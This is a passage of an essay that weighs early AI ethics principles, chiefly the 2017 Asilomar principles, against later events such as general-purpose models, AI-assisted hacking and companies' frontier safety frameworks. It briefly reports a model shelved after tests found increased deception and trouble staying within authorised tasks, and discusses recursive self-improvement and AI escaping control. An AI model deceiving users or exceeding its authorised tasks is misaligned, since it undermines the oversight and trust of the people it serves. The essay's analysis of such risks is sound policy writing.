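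The Dutch researchers in the Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence mainly feared that their country would fall behind the United States and China. They quoted an American think tank's prediction that AI would strengthen countries able to acquire datasets "of economic and military importance". They also cited the Asilomar principles, but only to support making AI robust and involving everyone concerned, and did not take up the principles' warnings about highly capable AI.

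### The Asilomar principles

Those warnings come from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which came out of a conference the institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The conference followed one in Puerto Rico two years earlier. CSER (2017), a Cambridge centre that studies risks to human survival, reports that Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded both the centre and Skype, took part.

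Before the conference, the institute surveyed the participants and drafted a list from their answers. The participants then discussed a revised version and kept only the points that 90 percent of the scientists accepted, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*. Statements that are hard to oppose, such as that AI should benefit as many people as possible, are more likely to reach that threshold. But some warnings about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, also reached it. The participants had chosen to attend a conference on the subject, so their agreement doesn't show what AI researchers in general believed.

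The 23 principles fall into three groups:

- Research issues (five principles). Investment in AI should come with funding for research on keeping it beneficial, and developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety.
- Ethics and values (thirteen principles). These cover subjects such as privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. If an autonomous system plays a part in a court's decision, a competent person should be able to audit its explanation.
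- Longer-term issues (five principles). These cover highly capable AI, catastrophic risks and AI that improves itself.

Most of the list therefore covers the same subjects as the other texts. The rule on courts would have applied to the criminal risk score COMPAS, if COMPAS counts as an autonomous system.

The most specific of the longer-term principles concerns recursive self-improvement. An AI system that is good at AI research can help build a better system, which can then do the research better still. Each round may take less time than the last, leaving people less time to notice and correct a fault. The participants wanted "strict safety and control measures" for systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or number.

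The Asilomar AI Principles advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since experts didn't agree on any. That caution now looks much better justified than the view the US National Science and Technology Council had expressed three months earlier, that general AI was at least decades away.

The Asilomar AI Principles have no means of enforcement. Campolo and colleagues described several codes, including these principles, as positive steps that relied on industry to adopt them voluntarily. More than 5,700 people have signed the principles, and in an older count about a third of the signatories were AI or robotics researchers. California's legislature endorsed them in 2018, and a resolution introduced there in 2023 reprints them all, according to LegiScan.

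### Present harms and future harms

People who focus on present harms can point to identifiable victims, such as a defendant held in jail because of a secret score. They can also check whether a remedy works by comparing error rates before and after, which nobody could do in 2017 for a superintelligent system.

The case for preparing early rests on how large a future harm might be and whether anyone could undo it. The Asilomar AI Principles called for efforts against a risk to match its "expected impact", which usually means the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills all eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance comes to 8,000. The result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure, which is a reason to distrust any precise figure but not to treat the risk as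 zero. The harm might also be impossible to reverse, since people might not be able to regain control of a system that had escaped it, whereas a court can stop using a bad risk score.

Campolo and colleagues also worried that institutions that collect data were gaining so much power over the people who generate it that the imbalance might soon be "very hard to reverse".

People concerned about AI's present harms and people concerned about existential risk have each accused the other side of missing what matters. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, later of AI Now, wrote in the New York Times that worrying about an existential threat from AI was "a distraction from the very real problems" it was already causing. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender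 and two co-authors replied that the letter ignored present harms such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that year that concerns like Gebru's were less serious than the possibility that AI would become more intelligent than people and take over.

The best experimental evidence doesn't support the claim that warnings about AI catastrophe distract the public from immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines to more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which remained their greater concern. However, this finding may not apply to agency budgets, where money spent on one risk can't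 be spent on another. Years of news coverage could also affect people differently from a few headlines.

Institutions sometimes choose between addressing harms such as bias and addressing catastrophic risk. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That decision might reflect a change in political priorities rather than competition for attention. EU lawmakers covered both subjects in one law, but its rules for general-purpose models took effect more than two years before its rules for hiring programs are due to. A lack of technical standards explains part of that gap. Better evidence would come from tracking how funders with fixed budgets divide their grants when interest in catastrophic risk rises.

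The Future of Life Institute has tried to address both current and future harms. It funded the Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, which includes essays on machine ethics and longer-term safety. In October 2023 it joined Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, in calling for three US policies against both kinds of harm. Some remedies serve both purposes. For example, an independent auditor with access to a model could test whether the model gives biased hiring advice and whether it helps people make weapons.

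### What the authors missed

In an introduction reprinted in beSpacific's *Information Technology Industry Council*, ITI admitted that it was "impossible to predict the full transformational nature" of AI. The table shows how far each group anticipated five later developments. It covers only AI Now's ten recommendations and the Dutch researchers' general priorities of teaching, an alliance and infrastructure.

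| Development | ITI | AI Now | UNI | Dutch researchers | Asilomar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | No | Partly: pre-trained models | No | No | Partly: no assumed limit on capabilities |
| Training on copyrighted work | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | No | No | Partly: ban on cyber warfare | No | No |
| Energy use | No | No | Partly: protection of ecosystems | No | No |
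| Concentrated computing power | Partly: wider access to computing | No | No | No | Partly: superintelligence for everyone's benefit |

A general-purpose model can write code, summarise a court file and answer a patient's questions without separate training for each task. AI Now came closest to anticipating how organisations would use such models. Its first recommendation covered "pre-trained models", which an agency uses or adapts after someone else has trained them. AI Now didn't foresee that millions of people would use the same few models for a wide range of tasks.

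None of the five groups raised the use of copyrighted work as training data. A $1.5 billion settlement over how Anthropic obtained such material, in this case pirated books, received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

On cybersecurity, ITI and the Asilomar participants were mostly concerned with protecting AI systems and data from attack. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) also considered AI as a tool for attackers, and predicted that it would make familiar attacks cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency judged that these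 were existing kinds of attack made faster, cheaper and more persistent, which closely fits the 2018 prediction.

UNI wanted AI to protect ecosystems, but it didn't mention electricity. In November 2016, a working group of Green members of the European Parliament called for energy efficiency, renewable technologies and less waste in robotics, as Clarke records. The Montreal Declaration added data centres two years later. Few people in 2016 would have guessed how much electricity AI would use. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the largest AI data centre had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which needs about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces.

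Most of the groups that considered concentration of power expected it to come from data. The Dutch researchers wanted access to health records, and Campolo and colleagues worried about who collects personal information. Data still matters, but a university with excellent health records can't train a leading model without chips that few organisations can afford. ITI did propose wider access to computing resources, though mainly to spread AI's economic benefits.

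In 2017, before most people had heard the word "deepfake", Campolo and colleagues also pointed out that machine learning could already produce realistic audio and video of public figures.

### Companies' frontier safety frameworks

The Asilomar participants referred to catastrophic risks without explaining how AI might cause them. Later efforts have been more specific. In April 2026, after discussions among more than 100 experts, the secretariat of another conference at Asilomar adopted principles on nuclear and biological security, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (2026).

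AI companies have written frontier safety frameworks, which are their own rules for their most capable models. Anthropic published one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks.

A company first names the dangerous abilities it will look for, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks or speeding up AI research. It then sets a threshold for each ability and tests new models against it. If a model crosses a threshold, the company has to add the safeguards planned for that level, and may have to hold the model back until they are ready.

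In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Asilomar participants had anticipated this kind of failure when they asked for assurance that the goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems match human values. ITI's commitment to human control is also relevant. AI Now had recommended the right procedure, a trial before release, but mainly to find bias and errors, so a model could pass the trial and still deceive its users.

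Recursive self-improvement is also no longer only a theory. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Five days later, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its framework's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. People still supervise this research, so it isn't yet the runaway process that the Asilomar participants feared. Their wording may also be too narrow, because it covers systems "designed to recursively self-improve", while Anthropic's Claude is a general-purpose model that people also use for research.

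The frameworks are still self-regulation. OpenAI wrote the standard that its model failed, ran the tests and made the decision. Since April 2025 its framework has allowed it to adjust its requirements, under certain conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The exception has some logic, because a company that keeps strict rules while its rivals drop theirs may lose customers without making the world much safer. But if every company had such an exception, a single careless release could lead them all to lower their standards, which the Asilomar participants wanted developers to cooperate to prevent.

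### Which proposals still work

Testing a general-purpose model before release still makes sense, but it can't be complete. A developer can test a hiring program by running it on 10,000 past applicants and counting the mistakes, but can't list everything people will do with a general-purpose model. The developer therefore has to choose which dangers to test for and may miss others.

That makes monitoring after release even more important than it was in 2017. But a company can only monitor a model closely if it runs it on its own computers. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can use the model privately. The British agency found that attackers were using cheap open models.

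Reporting rules written for single-purpose systems can also fit general-purpose models poorly. Under the EU's AI Act, "serious harm to property" appears to mean damage to physical objects, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, so a costly incident that damages no physical object might not count. The European Commission has partly filled this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a general-purpose model.

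Records of training data have turned out to be useful for more purposes than these documents proposed. AI Now wanted them mainly to find bias, as did the Association for Computing Machinery in January 2017. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers wanted manufacturers to register their training data so that people could establish who was legally responsible for a system. Such records could also help a novelist find out whether a company had used a book, and help a developer remove dangerous material. The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model was still good at hacking, so removing data is only a partial safeguard.

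Proposals that assume a system has a fixed purpose are harder to apply to general-purpose models. ITI wanted safeguards that suit the "specific context in which a particular system operates", and data that represents the people concerned. A general-purpose model has no single context, and nobody can say whom its data should represent. AI Now's suggestion that companies license multipurpose components only for approved uses has a similar problem, because a company can't review every request people type into a chatbot.

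These proposals still work for an organisation that uses the model for one task. A court that uses a chatbot to summarise bail files has a fixed purpose for it, so the court can check whether the summaries contain more errors about some groups of defendants than others. It would depend on the developer to find out whether the model behaves deceptively, because it lacks the staff and access to test for that.
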